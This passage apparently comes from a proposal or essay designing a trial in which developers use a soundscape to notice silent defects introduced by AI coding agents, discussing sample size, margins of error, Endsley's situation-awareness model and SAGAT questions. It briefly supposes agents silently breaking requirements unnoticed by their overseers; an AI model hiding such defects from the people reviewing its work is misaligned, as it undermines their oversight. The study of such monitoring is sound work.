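| Most people mute the soundscape within a few weeks | Counts against sound, however well it works at first | Has no bearing |

With 173 independent tasks in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about ten percentage points either way. If both groups caught 40%, the trial would therefore rule out a gain of 15 points but not one of eight. Results that seem to contradict Endsley's model would be weaker evidence against it if the SAGAT questions were unreliable or didn't cover the requirement that the agent had broken.

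The trial could also test the objection about passive processing. If listeners understood their agents' work better without making more of the decisions, poor feedback would look like a bigger cause of lost awareness than Endsley and Kiris thought. Developers in a fourth group could work with the screen only and write one test themselves before each agent started. If they caught more silent defects than the soundscape group, taking a more active part in the work would be a better use of developers' time than listening to a soundscape.
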